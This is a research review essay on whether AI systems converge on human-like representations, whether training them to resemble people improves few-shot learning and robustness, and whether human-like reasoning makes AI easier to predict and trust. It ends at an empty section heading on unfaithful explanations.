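Some of the mistakes people and models make look alike. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. In 8% of the models' wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle.

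### Do capable systems converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different designs, training data and tasks are converging on one representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and models trained on either should come to represent the reality that produced both.

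The main measure is neighbour overlap. For a photograph of a beach, it compares the ten other photographs that a vision model encodes most similarly with the ten other captions that a language model encodes most similarly to the beach caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs in the first group, the overlap for the beach photograph is 0.3. The score is the average over all photographs. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, even though neither kind was trained on the other's data.

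Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge on similar representations. Each added training task rules out representations that don't work for it, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger models can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to find the best one. Finally, networks tend to favour simple solutions that fit the data, and larger networks do so more strongly, which further narrows the range of solutions.

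The first major challenge concerned measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models can look more alike by chance. They have more units, and with many units and few items, measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) give even unrelated systems a positive score. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

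To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, recalculate the best match, and repeat this 200 times. They then rescale the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The threshold is a value that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and scores below it count as 0. If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. The table shows how strongly each measure of similarity to vision models correlated with the language models' capability, before and after this correction.

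| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are increasingly alike in which items they place close to each other, but not in how they arrange the items overall. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis because Aristotle was interested in relations between things.

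Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove a trend. The threshold for a best match over layers depends on the number of independent directions in a model's activity, which is a property of that model alone. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of picking the best match, the trend in CKA kept its original direction after correction. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

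Neighbour overlap is also disputed. Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses when researchers use many more pictures but still count only ten neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change in what the test measures. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a beach may be other seaside scenes, while among a million they may be nearly identical beaches in different light. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed fairly stable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates agreement about relations between items from agreement about distances. So the evidence for convergence is good for rough similarity but unsettled for anything finer.

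*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models may share spurious patterns in their data. A simpler problem for the comparison with people is that human representations may be inaccurate even if models do converge on the true structure of the world. Someone who judges Linda by resemblance is using a helpful but imperfect guide to probability, and a system with a more accurate model of the world would be less likely to make the same error. The hypothesis therefore predicts human-like AI only to the extent that human representations are accurate too.

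Huh and colleagues expect neural networks to have some similarity to brains because both face similar problems. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns this into a testable prediction: if brains share the representation that models converge on, whatever drives that convergence should also make models more like brains.

### Does accuracy eventually reduce human-likeness?

In vision, more accurate networks were also more like the primate brain for some years, but then the trend reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of image-recognition networks with primate vision. As networks improved to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, they also got better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. At that level, the best networks explained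 roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond it, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet, predicted them about as well as a small network from 2019.

The same reversal appeared in recordings of how neurons respond to different parts of a picture. It appeared again when the researchers compared the parts of a picture that people marked as important for recognising an object with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Accurate networks often relied on backgrounds or watermarks that people ignored.

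These results are more informative than a fall in shared errors, such as DeepSeek-R1's on everyday reasoning. Part of that fall is automatic, because a model that is right more often has fewer errors to share. Higher accuracy doesn't automatically make a network bad at predicting neurons' responses or make it use watermarks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already reported the decline in the match with neurons, so more than one analysis has found it. But the decline concerns networks that classify images, and the more accurate ones were also newer and differed in many other ways.

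The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. Huh and colleagues mostly measured how similar models are to one another, while Linsley and colleagues measured how similar they are to primates. Models could converge on a shared way of recognising objects that relies partly on cues people don't use, which would explain both sets of results. The vision results do count against the stronger idea that increasing accuracy will keep making networks more like brains. The opposite idea, that accuracy always reduces human-likeness past some level, is also too strong, because the four models with above-human accuracy on silhouettes made human-like errors.

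### Scale, data and objective

Size alone seems to matter little. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested how often image networks agree with people about which of three objects is the odd one out. Accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted this agreement (a correlation of 0.099), and neither making a network larger nor changing its architecture consistently helped. Changing the training objective, the measure a network is trained to improve, made a substantial difference even when the architecture stayed the same. Training on larger and more varied data, or on pictures with text, also made a substantial difference. Studdiford and colleagues found that the number of parameters in language models also had little influence once they accounted for the models' other features.

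Athreya and Malladi's results support the same conclusion. Among the simpler image networks, those trained to match pictures with captions did best on objects and silhouettes, while those trained without labels or captions did best on colour. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture made the least human-like errors on silhouettes.

Linsley and colleagues found that, among less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data better predicted neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, none of the features they examined, including size, architecture and variety of data, explained the differences in prediction. Further increases in accuracy or training data may therefore stop improving these predictions.

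The training objective may also explain why base language models keep getting better at predicting people while accurate image classifiers have become less like them. A base model learns to predict what people write, so learning how people err helps it. An image classifier is rewarded only for the right label, so if a watermark predicts the label, training rewards using it. Post-training a language model is more like training a classifier, because it rewards correct or helpful answers whether or not a person would have given them. None of these studies compared the two kinds of system directly, so this explanation is a conjecture.

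## Do models work better when trained to resemble people?

A child who has seen one giraffe at a zoo can usually recognise one in a cartoon. People learn from very few examples and cope well when circumstances change, but AI systems have often been worse at both. Every learner needs some inductive bias, so it seems sensible to copy the human one, at least for tasks that people define. "Animal" and "furniture" are human categories, and a system that already groups things as people do should need fewer examples to learn them.

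In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would probably learn little, because alchemists classify materials in a way that doesn't match how the materials behave.

If a model improves when researchers make it more human-like, there are at least three possible reasons. The human structure itself may help, because people organise the world in a way that suits learning. The human data may instead supply extra information, such as the fact that lizards are animals, in which case another source of the same facts would help just as much. Or the gain may come from ordinary regularisation, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. To distinguish these explanations,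 researchers need control models that get the same treatment without the human structure or data.

### Few-shot learning and the U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths begin with a game. Alice and Bob both know a set of objects, and each has a mental map of how similar those objects are. Alice then sees a new object, and Bob has to work out where it belongs from Alice's answers to questions such as "Is it closer to the cat than to the car?" If their maps match, each answer gives Bob one bit of useful information. If their maps disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer gives Bob only

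C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

bits, so Bob needs at least 1/C answers for each useful bit.

| Agreement between Alice and Bob | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

Low agreement helps because Bob can reverse the answers. If the maps disagree on 90% of questions and Bob knows to reverse every answer, he gets 90% right. A learner should therefore do worst at 50% agreement and better as agreement rises or falls from there, giving a U-shaped relation between agreement and performance.

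Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 image-recognition networks matched more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. They then trained simple classifiers on the networks' representations, using between 1 and 80 examples of each of 100 kinds of object. The five most human-like networks learned best, and the five least human-like learned better than the five closest to average. The three groups ranked in the same order at recognising unusual pictures.

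| Test pictures | Most human-like five | Average five | Least human-like five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Alignment with people predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

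From these results, Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that close alignment with people is often sufficient for good few-shot learning but not necessary. A network that starts out very unlike people might get worse as it becomes moderately human-like, so developers with too few human judgements to align it closely may do better to leave it as it is.

The study is correlational, and it mainly controlled for ImageNet accuracy. Networks trained on more images, or trained to copy another network's outputs, tended to be both more human-like and better at few-shot learning. Either kind of training could explain the link even if human-like structure doesn't itself help. At the other end of the U, every network in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. That may be due to how these networks are trained rather than to their being unlike people.

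The theory also fits the data less closely than the matching shapes suggest. The theory's low point is at 50% agreement, but the experiment measured each network's distance from the average alignment of all 491 networks. A network whose map was unrelated to the human one would still agree with people about half the time by chance, so the least human-like networks probably don't disagree with people systematically enough for Bob's trick to explain their success.

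### Reshaping a vision model with human judgements

A more direct test is to make a network more human-like and see whether it improves. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of what such training should correct. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background and texture.

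Muttenthaler and co-authors first left the network unchanged and learned only a linear transformation of its representations to better predict people's odd-one-out choices. An unrestricted transformation matched people slightly better than one that also preserved each picture's nearest neighbours, but it did worse on ordinary vision tasks. The human judgements mostly concern broad differences, such as animals versus vehicles, so an unrestricted transformation can probably blur finer ones, such as those between breeds of dog.

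Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, extended this into a method for retraining whole networks. They began with a "teacher", a strong vision model called SigLIP, and replaced each of its representations x with

x′ = Wx + b

They adjusted W and b until the teacher's probability for each odd-one-out choice matched the estimated share of people who would make that choice. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, which protects the finer distinctions. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and the ceiling, set by how often people agree with each other, is 66.7%.

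Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to generate far more judgements than researchers could collect from people. They sorted more than a million photographs into 500 clusters based on the teacher's representations. They then drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set.

Finally, they trained other "student" networks to reproduce those probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the three possible pairs in a set probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 of being the most similar, and a student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The student's penalty is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the pairs, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Here it is about 0.36, and it would be 0 if the two matched exactly. A second penalty kept the student's weights close to their starting values.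 The teacher is necessary because the human judgements cover only 1,854 pictures. As Lampinen and Greff explain, a network trained directly on so few pictures quickly overfits and loses much of what it had learned before.

Retraining made the students more human-like. On sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 35% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. The retrained networks were also less certain about sets that people took longer to decide on. One standard network had encoded lizards close to plants and fruit of similar colour or texture, and retraining moved the lizards closer to other animals.

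Performance on other tasks mostly improved too. The table includes results from a longer version of the study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

| Task | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|
| Learning a category from one example | Better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset |
| Recognising new subtypes, such as unfamiliar dog breeds | Better for every network |
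| Photographs that fool most networks | Better for all the main networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures | Up 1.8 points on average, but SigLIP networks slightly worse |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | Up 1.4 points on average, but SigLIP networks slightly worse |
| Comparing small distorted patches | Very small changes, mostly gains, with one network worse on some distortions |

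The most informative control used a teacher that had not been trained on the human judgements, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. One student, ViT-B, matched people's odd-one-out choices 34.9% of the time before retraining, 47.5% after retraining with this unadjusted teacher, and 60.5% after retraining with the human-adjusted one. The human data therefore accounted for about half of the total gain.

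Human data mattered less for learning from one example. According to the longer version of the study, most of the improvement came from the teacher's own knowledge and the method of copying it. The human adjustment added a small but statistically significant gain, with better results in 80 of 110 comparisons. Regularisation can't easily explain this gain, because both sets of students had the same penalties.

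Students also did clearly worse when they learned from random sets of three pictures than when the sets came from the clusters. Choosing the sets by ImageNet's category labels worked as well as using the clusters. Human-like judgements don't replace ordinary training, though. A network that started with random weights and learned only from the teacher's judgements reached about 27% accuracy on ImageNet from one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

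The evidence that human adjustment helps is stronger for recognising new subtypes. Even SigLIP improved after training on its own human-adjusted judgements, which are unlikely to have taught it new visual facts. But training a network on its own outputs can also act as regularisation, so the improvement is at best suggestive evidence that the human adjustment helped.

None of these controls separates the effect of human structure from the effect of extra information. Retraining moved pictures in the same broad category closer together in the model's representations, and a dictionary's hierarchy of categories contains much of the same information. If a teacher model adjusted with such a hierarchy produced equally good student models, the benefit would come from category information, such as the fact that lizards are animals, and human judgements would be just a convenient source of it. Muttenthaler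 and colleagues also say that perfect alignment with people may not be desirable, because human judgement has flaws and contradictions.

### Mixing generative and discriminative training

Networks can also become more human-like without being trained on human judgements. In May 2026, Chang Ortega and colleagues studied the balance between discriminative training, which teaches a network to tell categories apart, and generative training, which teaches it what pictures are likely to occur. Earlier comparisons of the two usually involved networks that also differed in design, size and data.

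Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem by using one kind of network for both goals. It gives each picture x a score s for every label y, and the scores determine both how likely a label is and how likely the picture is:

p(y | x) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s)

p(x) is proportional to Σ exp(s)

Suppose one picture scores 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another scores 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". Each has about a 98% probability of being a cat, because the label depends only on the difference between the scores. But the first picture is about 20 times as likely to occur, because both its scores are higher by 3 and e³ ≈ 20. A setting α controls the mix of discriminative and generative training, from purely discriminative at 0 to purely generative at 1.

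They trained 11 networks across this range and compared them with people in six ways. The best match was always at an intermediate mix.

| Comparison with people | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a picture matter for recognising it | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which distorted patch looks closer to the original | 0.6 |
| How labels divide on ambiguous pictures | 0.8 |

For errors on distorted pictures and for the choice between shape and texture, the best mix was around 0.5 to 0.6. The gloss result revises a 2021 finding that a generative network predicted people's gloss judgements better than a discriminative one of a different design. With the design held fixed, the purely discriminative network predicted the judgements better than the purely generative one, and an even mix did better than both.

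Purely generative training doesn't teach a network to name objects, and several of the comparisons depend on naming, so its failure is less surprising than it looks. Preference for shape over texture also kept rising as training became more generative. Networks between the two extremes apparently score best on that comparison only because the measure also counts accuracy. It is more informative that purely discriminative networks, which can name objects, never matched people best.

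Extra information from human judgements can't explain these results, since the networks were given none. Chang Ortega and colleagues also tested the pretrained component that compresses the pictures for the networks trained on ImageNet. On its own, it matched people less well than the mixed networks did, so it wasn't the source of the gain. Regularisation could still explain the results, because learning which pictures are likely may discourage a network from relying on small patches of texture. Wolff and colleagues reproduced part of the apparent advantage of generative models just by blurring the pictures given to a discriminative one.

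This study measured how closely networks resemble people, and its results fit the idea that human vision combines both kinds of learning. It did not test whether that resemblance makes a network more useful, so it gives engineers no direct reason to want a human-like one.

### Humanline training

The methods above copy how people group or see things. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, instead build a cognitive bias into the training of language models. They were trying to explain why online training on feedback usually gives better results than offline training. In offline training, a model learns from a fixed collection of good and bad answers, often written by other models. In online training, which takes much longer, the model keeps producing new answers and learning from their scores.

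Their explanation uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. People tend to give rare, extreme outcomes too much weight and common ones too little. A standard formula for the weight people give to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is below 1 for most people. If γ is 0.6, a 1% chance of a jackpot counts as about 6%, and a 90% chance of winning something counts as about 70%.

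Liu and colleagues treat a model's answer as the outcome of a gamble. The size of the outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a reference copy. They prove that training comes close to maximising the value people perceive if answers appear in training with the probabilities people perceive. Online answers come from the current model, so they should match those probabilities more closely than old answers from a different model. The argument depends on people misjudging the probability of text in the same way they misjudge the probability of winning money, but nobody has measured whether they do.

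If that is why online training works, developers could adjust offline training to have the same effect. Humanline training makes two changes.

- **Syncing:** every few steps, the reference copy takes on the weights the model had just before its latest update. In ordinary offline training the reference never changes. The idea is that people judge outcomes against current expectations.
- **Clipping:** the ratio for each token must stay between 0.22 and 4.48. If training raises a word's probability from 2% to 10%, the ratio is 5, so the method treats it as 4.48 and the word stops influencing the update.

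Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with three training methods, DPO, KTO and GRPO. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| Method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

Humanline closed the gap in all three cases, and with GRPO it took less than a sixth as long as online training. But without the correction for length, KTO improved only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online training. Adding humanline to online training helped only slightly, as the theory predicts.

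On mathematics problems, a smaller model reached 59.3% accuracy both with ordinary online training and with a humanline version that collected new answers 64 times less often. Syncing the reference model at every step made training collapse on this task, so the reference had to change more slowly. Good data was also still necessary, since a 27-billion-parameter model matched online training when its offline answers came from one model but fell about ten points short when they came from another. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says the Chinese coding model GLM-5 uses a related combination of online and humanline training.

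The ordinary and humanline versions learned from the same answers, so extra information can't explain the offline gains. The researchers removed each change in turn and found that syncing provided most of the improvement, although clipping was also needed to match online training. An existing method that updates the reference differently did much worse, so updating the reference isn't enough by itself.

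It is much less clear that the human distortion causes the improvement. Syncing and clipping both limit how far a model can move at once, and engineers first introduced clipping to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping is a special case of a sampling rule derived from prospect theory. But the version of the rule that describes people uses a random threshold, while clipping is the extreme case in which the threshold is fixed, so clipping does not reproduce the human curve.

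The choice of limits isn't evidence of a specifically human pattern either. The best range allowed equal movement up and down on a logarithmic scale, and several lopsided ranges did about as well. A better test would build in a distortion that people don't have, such as giving rare outcomes too little weight, while limiting each update just as strongly. If that distortion worked as well, regularisation would be the better explanation.

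The experiments also don't show that humanline models think more like people. Liu and colleagues measured answer quality and accuracy in mathematics, not whether the trained models overestimate rare events. A model could learn faster because of a human-like distortion in its training and still give the correct odds of winning a lottery.

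## Are AI systems that reason like people easier to understand and trust?

Human-like reasoning could be worth having even if it doesn't make a model more accurate, because people might be more willing to let it decide for them. Keswani and colleagues argue this about high-stakes decisions. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to use an AI to choose which dying patient gets a kidney. One system decides as the doctor would when calm and rested. Another makes similar choices by a method that the doctor understands but finds foreign. Keswani and colleagues think many doctors would prefer the first.

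They propose that the AI should reason as its user would with enough time and information, and report that reasoning faithfully. They argue that some people, organisations and governments may refuse to delegate high-stakes decisions to any other kind of AI, but they don't claim that this kind is always best.

Keswani and colleagues cite some supporting evidence. In one study, dermatologists trusted a melanoma-detecting AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. In another, military triage experts were more willing to delegate to an AI that seemed to make decisions the way they would. But Keswani and colleagues knew of no study that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think like them.

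### What people say they want

They therefore surveyed 150 people in the United States, leaving out eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary systems:

- **Process-Hidden AI** gives no accurate account of how it reached its decision.
- **Machine-Reasoning AI** explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the user's.
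- **Human-Reasoning AI** explains itself accurately and reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would.

The survey asked participants to assume that all three were equally accurate, and 86.6% could then imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. This is a low bar, because one such situation is enough.

Participants then chose a system for each of 16 uses. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including moral advice, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud, and towards Process-Hidden AI for forecasting the weather and scheduling meetings.

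These choices don't show whether people want human reasoning or just want to understand what the AI is doing, since a system that "can feel foreign" sounds hard to follow. A ranking question about kidney allocation and self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes separates the two better, because some of its options described machine reasoning that was easy to understand. Participants still ranked human-like reasoning higher, even when they could adjust the machine reasoning but not the human-like reasoning. The question stipulated that every system matched the user's decisions equally often, so participants seem to care about the reasons as well as the decisions.

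However, similar reasoning did not matter most as the stakes rose. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how much each of five qualities would increase their trust, for decisions they considered high-stakes and low-stakes.

| Quality of the AI | Increase in rating from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Explains itself clearly | 0.80 |
| Corrects biases the user would be prone to | 0.76 |
| Applies its strategy accurately and reliably | 0.65 |
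| Lets the user adjust its strategy | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would with enough time and information | 0.37 |

A survey like this can show that a preference exists and roughly where it is strongest, but not whether people would let such a system make a real decision, or whether they would understand a human-like system better once they used it. Because accuracy was always equal, the survey also can't show how much accuracy people would give up for a human-like system. If that system made one more fatal mistake in every hundred cases, many of the same people might choose differently.

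### A kidney allocation model built from human rules

To offer people such a system, engineers need a way to capture how someone reasons. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, do this for choices between two kidney patients. Their model has two stages. It first "edits" each fact about a patient, for example by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some". It then adds up the edited values and compares the totals:

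P(choose A) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values for fact i, hᵢ is the editing rule for that fact, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. The model learns the editing rules from one person's choices. An ordinary preference model multiplies each fact's value by a fixed weight, so a third dependant counts as much as the first.

Cousins and colleagues also prove that this formula can describe anyone whose choices meet a few conditions. One condition is that the order of the patients makes no difference. Another is that a person's choices between A and B and between B and C determine their choice between A and C.

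They tested the method partly on simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew. One gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependants, and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years. Suppose it has to choose between these two (invented) patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 8 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
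| Dependants | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1 | 2 |

B scores one point higher than A. The simulation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference, so it chooses B about 84% of the time. If A had one dependant instead of three, the scores would not change. The two-stage model recovered the jumps at one dependant and at six years from this decision-maker's choices. It predicted new choices with 76% accuracy, compared with 74% for a weighted sum and 68% for a decision tree.

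The real data came from 55 people in two studies, who made an average of more than 300 usable choices each. The table shows how often each kind of model correctly predicted choices that were not in its training data.

| Model | Study 1 (15 people) | Study 2 (40 people) | Simulated (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
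| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

So the human-like structure did not reduce accuracy, but for real people it was barely more accurate than a weighted sum. One reason may be that most facts in these studies had only three possible values, such as zero, one or two dependants, which limits how much difference a threshold can make.

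Because the accuracies are so close, the main support for the rules comes from the interviews mentioned earlier, in which people described using thresholds. The rules also give a more detailed account of how a person decides. In one participant's model, extra years of life counted only when a patient had no dependants, and having one dependant instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. The participant could read this and object to it. The claim that such models are easier to understand remains a reasonable guess, because Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand or trust them.

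### Predicting where a system will fail

A separate argument for human-like AI is that people may find it easier to predict. Nobody can test a system on every task, so people see a few answers and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function and show how it can lead a more capable model to perform worse in practice.

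In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. The same user may conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of all three types of question, it will get a third of them wrong, even though it can answer everything the first model can and more.

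Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it answered another question, and then estimated the chance again. For most random pairs of questions, their estimate didn't change. Changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict which pairs would cause them.

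The researchers used that small model to stand in for people and scored eight language models on how well their successes matched human expectations. GPT-4 scored highest for a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest for a user who demands 99% confidence, which suggests that its impressive answers encouraged too much trust on other questions. But scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old. The arithmetic example is a stronger reason to take the problem seriously than this small difference.

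In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied what people assume when they generalise about AI performance. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT did better overall (82% against 67%), and the problems that people found hard were no harder for it than the rest. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, a tendency Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. But the accuracy they predicted fell only about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for another person.

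Projection led to worse decisions in a second experiment. Participants delegated 60 problems one at a time to either a person or an AI, and saw each result. The problems came in two colours.

| Problems | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

Participants then chose whether people or the AI would handle ten more blue problems and ten more green ones. The best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best plan.

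The researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents and expectant parents real answers from Dewey that missed the point. Some errors were understandable, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were equally useless but stranger, such as recommending baby food. After the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the understandable ones. The stranger errors therefore drove some people away from a chatbot that was usually helpful.

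These experiments suggest two opposite remedies. Developers could make a system's strengths and weaknesses more like a person's, so that people's projections are more accurate, or make the system look less human, so that people project less. Giving a system a human manner without human-like abilities seems the worst choice, because it encourages people to assume wrongly that its abilities are like a person's.

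According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people can often predict which images an AI will misclassify, but they tend to distrust a detector that fails on an image that looks easy. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites research in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. If so, improving the models won't by itself make people's predictions more reliable.

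### Predictable without being human-like

People know what a calculator can do and readily rely on it, even though it is nothing like a person. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* to explain a result they didn't expect. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

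The average bid fell from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21 as the tool failed more often. Bids averaged $0.23 when the tool failed on easy diagrams and $0.25 when it failed on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were easy to learn because the failures were always at one end of the difficulty range. If so, people can accept a strange pattern of errors as long as they can see what it is. Dewey's users saw only a few odd answers, with no clear pattern to learn.

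*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 1,250 people looked at social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher. People predicted best when the algorithm followed a concept that was coherent and came easily to mind, and applied it as they would. If any of these three conditions was missing, they did little better than chance.

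Complexity mattered much less than whether an algorithm ranked posts by a familiar concept. People could predict a large language model that did this, but not some algorithms that only counted certain words. An algorithm was predictable when its rankings matched people's own judgments about a concept they already had, even if it didn't reason as they did. A system that also reasoned like its users might keep agreeing with them in unfamiliar cases, but this experiment didn't test that.

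We can also use measurement instead of intuition to predict whether a system will succeed at a task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring a system's level on each of several abilities and comparing those levels with what the task demands. Similarly, if an athlete can jump at most two metres, we can predict failure at three without knowing how the athlete trains. This could work for systems very unlike humans, if testers have identified the abilities a task requires.

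### Should trust follow performance?

In a 2021 paper that Keswani and colleagues quote, Korteling and co-authors write that "trust in AI should be primarily based on its objective performance". On this view, a patient should want the most accurate diagnosis, regardless of how the system reaches it.

Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important reasons to trust an AI and that many uses don't need human-like reasoning, but they reply that people want it, or would benefit from it, in some important settings. This only partly answers the objection, which is about what people should trust rather than what they do trust. Cousins and colleagues have a better reply for cases like kidney allocation. There is no agreed right answer about who should get the kidney, so nobody can independently score the system's performance and users have to judge it by its reasons. For a cancer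 diagnosis, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out, Korteling and co-authors' view is much more convincing.

Critics also argue that human-like reasoning would reduce accuracy too much. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why it must, and they cite the kidney results. They add that a model might learn more from less data if it learned from people's descriptions of their reasoning as well as from their choices. They would start with narrow tasks, where a model has to account for fewer facts.

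The kidney results are weaker support than they look, because "accuracy" there means matching the person's own choices, which a model built to resemble human reasoning should do well. Human-like reasoning might make a model less accurate on tasks with an independent right answer, such as forecasting the weather, and these results don't test that.

### Unearned trust and unfaithful explanations

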